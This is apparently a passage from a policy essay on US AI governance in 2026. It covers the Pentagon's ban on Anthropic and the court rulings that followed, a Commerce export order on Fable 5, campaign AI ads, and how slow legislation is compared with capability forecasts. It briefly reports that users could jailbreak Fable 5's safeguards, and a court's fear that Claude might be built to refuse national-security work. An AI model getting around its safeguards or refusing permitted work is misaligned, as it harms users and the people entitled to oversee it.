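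The new House will have other ways to pressure developers. Before the election, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were pushing for a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was reportedly open to the idea, though members of existing committees may not want to share their authority over AI. The committee could investigate companies without Trump's agreement, but it could not impose new rules on them.

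### Can supporters of safeguards rely on shocks?

Drago and Laine predicted little change after small malfunctions and dramatic change after a large attack. The events of 2026 fall between these cases. Mythos affected policy because of its capabilities, before it had caused any disaster, and the later incidents led to investigations and a good deal of drafting. Shocks can therefore give supporters of safeguards more leverage, at least for a while.

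A president can respond to a shock much faster than Congress. Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews within about two months of the Mythos announcement, while the Senate talks stalled less than three weeks after an agreement seemed imminent. Shocks are therefore more likely to lead to executive measures, which the same president or the next can drop. Executive measures can also concentrate control over AI in a few officials, the outcome Drago and Laine feared.

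Preparation can make up for some of this. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft soon after Mythos partly because Obernolte had been working on a bill for months and the states had already written much of the text. If another shock comes in 2027, legislators can start from the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft. But supporters of safeguards can't choose when a shock comes, and one that comes a few weeks before an election may not lead to a law.

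They also depend on finding out about failures. The public learned about many of the 2026 incidents because OpenAI chose to publish them. A company that discloses its failures and then receives 16 hostile questions from a senator has a reason to disclose less next time. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce this problem, so even a mild transparency law may help its supporters win stronger ones later. But the anonymous summaries California will begin publishing in January 2027 may reveal too little to alarm anyone.

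## Do these episodes test the power that AI itself would give?

These episodes test that power only to a small extent. From 2023 to 2026 the AI industry mostly had the political power that any rich industry has: money for lobbyists and campaigns, old friendships with politicians, and investment that governments want to attract. The closing-window argument is mainly about a later stage, when governments need AI more than they need workers and taxpayers. There are early signs of that dependence, especially in the military. But twice in 2026 the federal government used its power against a frontier developer, with severe effects.

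One way to separate the two kinds of power is to ask whether an equally rich industry selling something else would have had the same influence. Such an industry clearly would have had the same influence through campaign money. Crypto doesn't replace anyone's work, yet its Fairshake network spent more than five times as much on the 2026 elections as pro-industry AI super PACs spent on federal candidates.

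### Growth, markets and taxes

Investment probably gives the industry more influence than donations. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated the same month that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A president who wants growth and a rising stock market has good reason to avoid rules that might end the boom.

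Furman's figure overstates the dependence. It includes software and computers that have little to do with AI, and the United States imports much of the equipment. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates would have been lower and other industries would have invested more. The economy also depends here on companies' spending, as it did on spending by house-builders and railway companies in earlier booms, and that dependence could vanish if investors lost confidence.

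The tax figures are more relevant to the closing-window argument, and they show how little the United States resembles the oil states in Drago and Laine's comparison. In fiscal year 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Corporate income tax from all industries supplied about 11%. AI companies' employees and shareholders paid some of the individual income tax, so the industry's full contribution was larger than its corporate tax. Still, the federal government had a very strong financial reason to keep people in work.

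Local governments often compete for investment, but many communities turned it away in the data-centre votes of November 2026.

### How much the military relies on AI

The Defense Department has taken up AI very quickly. GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million were "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Officials also boasted of using AI to write the department's reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This use deserves more attention than the user numbers because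 legislators rely on such reports to supervise the military.

These figures measure use, and an organisation can use a tool heavily without depending on it. The platform is also for the department's own staff, about 3 million military and civilian workers whom the government still has to recruit, pay and keep reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues expect the state's implicit need for its people to disappear once AI does their jobs, and that has not happened.

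The department also has several suppliers. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 1 September that the department had added models from OpenAI and xAI. The military may therefore come to depend on the AI industry without any one company being able to dictate terms. A developer with a long lead over its rivals would be in a much stronger position.

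### AI-made advertisements

Political campaigns used AI on a large scale for the first time in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by 4 September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220, with spending of $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the election, total spending stood at $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups had made 90% of the advertisements (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

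The comparison with 2024 mostly reflects how small that year's total was, which it implies was about $60,000. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to promote the advertisements, and they would have had to pay to promote ordinary ones too. AI mainly makes advertisements cheaper and faster to produce.

None of these counts measures whether the advertisements won votes. Republicans used AI most and lost both chambers of Congress, which is some evidence against a very large effect, but 2026 was a bad year for them anyway. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact hardly changes votes in general elections, which is another reason to doubt that the advertisements won many.

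Chatbots may persuade people better than advertisements do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with an AI model that argued for one candidate. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually find for video advertisements. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and most voters would not sit through one with a campaign's chatbot.

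Even if AI turns out to be very persuasive, everyone in politics can buy it. It would give opponents of safeguards an advantage only if they had better models than supporters did, or if a developer secretly made a widely used chatbot favour its own political interests. There is no evidence of either in the fights over SB 1047, the moratorium or the state laws.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If usefulness to the government gives a developer political power, Anthropic should have had plenty by early 2026. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare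 and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that legislators had written surveillance law without AI in mind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputed.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments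 such as Hegseth's. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic.

The designation rested on two statutes. Congress passed the first after a 2010 report on foreign threats to military computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court and got opposite results.

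In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The first statute gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

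The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the second statute. On 25 September, a panel ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

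In September, before the courts had finished, the military expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing an important supplier took about seven months, so the government's dependence on Anthropic gave the company very little protection.

One episode is evidence to the contrary. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's ban and ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the new model. At about that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. Agencies were free to do so because Lin's order had already suspended the ban. Still, this is probably the clearest case in these years of a developer gaining influence from what its AI could do rather than from its money.

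### The order on Fable 5

That influence did not protect Anthropic for long. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

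Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could get round the models' safeguards, known as jailbreaking (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaking technique it had seen uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because the government did not publish its evidence.

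Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is actually released. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but under its own past guidance, potential access is not a release.

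No court had settled the question when the order ended. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Four days later the government lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

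### Power over a company is not a safeguard

These two cases are evidence against the idea that frontier developers had already become too useful for the government to control. They provide much less evidence about whether the public can control AI, because Hegseth and Lutnick used wide discretion for purposes they chose themselves, whereas a safeguard is a binding rule.

The Pentagon's purpose was to remove restrictions. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were terms in a contract that the company could rewrite, so they were not safeguards in this sense either. But the government punished Anthropic for insisting on them, and no binding law on AI surveillance replaced them, which left citizens with no more protection than before.

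The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, makes a serious argument about democracy. It holds that officials accountable to the public should decide how the country fights, and that a profit-seeking company should have no veto. This is persuasive for military operations but less so for surveillance of Americans, because voters have a harder time holding officials to account when those officials can closely watch their critics. Congress could address both concerns by writing the limits itself.

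The Fable 5 order was closer to a safeguard, since it restricted a model that officials thought dangerous. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. But outsiders could not say what standard Fable 5 had failed or how it later passed. Fortune reported that Lutnick said the government had made sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but officials decided what those interests were. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. The speculation may be wrong, but the public can't check because the order is secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing.

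Officials can also gain power from AI and later block safeguards. A president with automated surveillance and obedient AI systems in the army might resist limits on those tools more effectively than any company could. Punishing developers could also discourage some of them from supporting safeguards. In an internal memo reported in the press, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic has continued to speak out and has doubled its gifts to Public First Action since February, but a smaller developer might have been frightened into silence.

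### Two clocks

Even if supporters of safeguards keep all their present leverage, they may not have time to use it. Whether they do depends on how long laws take and how soon AI might become capable enough to change who holds power.

| Measure | Proposed | Signed | In force | Time from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
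| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months |
| SB 315, Illinois | May 2026 (final text) | July 2026 | January 2027; audits January 2028 | About 7 months; audits about 19 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | July 2026 | – | – | Over 4 months so far |
| Fable 5 order, federal | – | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Same day |

The table makes the legislatures look faster than they were, because it restarts the count with each new bill. California's Assembly privacy committee proposed outside audits for SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. The first compulsory audits will begin in Illinois in January 2028, about three and a half years later. Wiener proposed a duty to prevent catastrophic harm in February 2024, and no state had such a duty in force in December 2026.

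The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks very capable AI will come sooner than that. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, such systems are about as likely as not to exist before Illinois's first audits begin.

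Others expect more time. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities was two to three years away. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved at New York's pace would take effect in November 2028, near the start of that range. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly however good the technology is. On their view, legislatures have time to try a rule, see how it works and amend it.

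These forecasts are too far apart to set a deadline. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. Before the update, even its forecaster with the earliest dates gave only a 50% chance of such AI researchers before 2029. Capability is also different from political power. A model that outperforms every expert in December 2027 would not by then have replaced the country's taxpayers and soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption therefore matters even if the fastest forecasts are right, though a government or company with such a model might use it to gain power before the rest of the economy adopts it.

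Legislators can speed up safeguards. Illinois could have started its audits a year earlier, and New York's new office can add reporting duties without another vote. Congress can also act quickly when it is frightened. In 2008, it approved a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. But that law gave the Treasury secretary very broad discretion, and a rushed AI law might give similar discretion to the officials whose power most needs limits.
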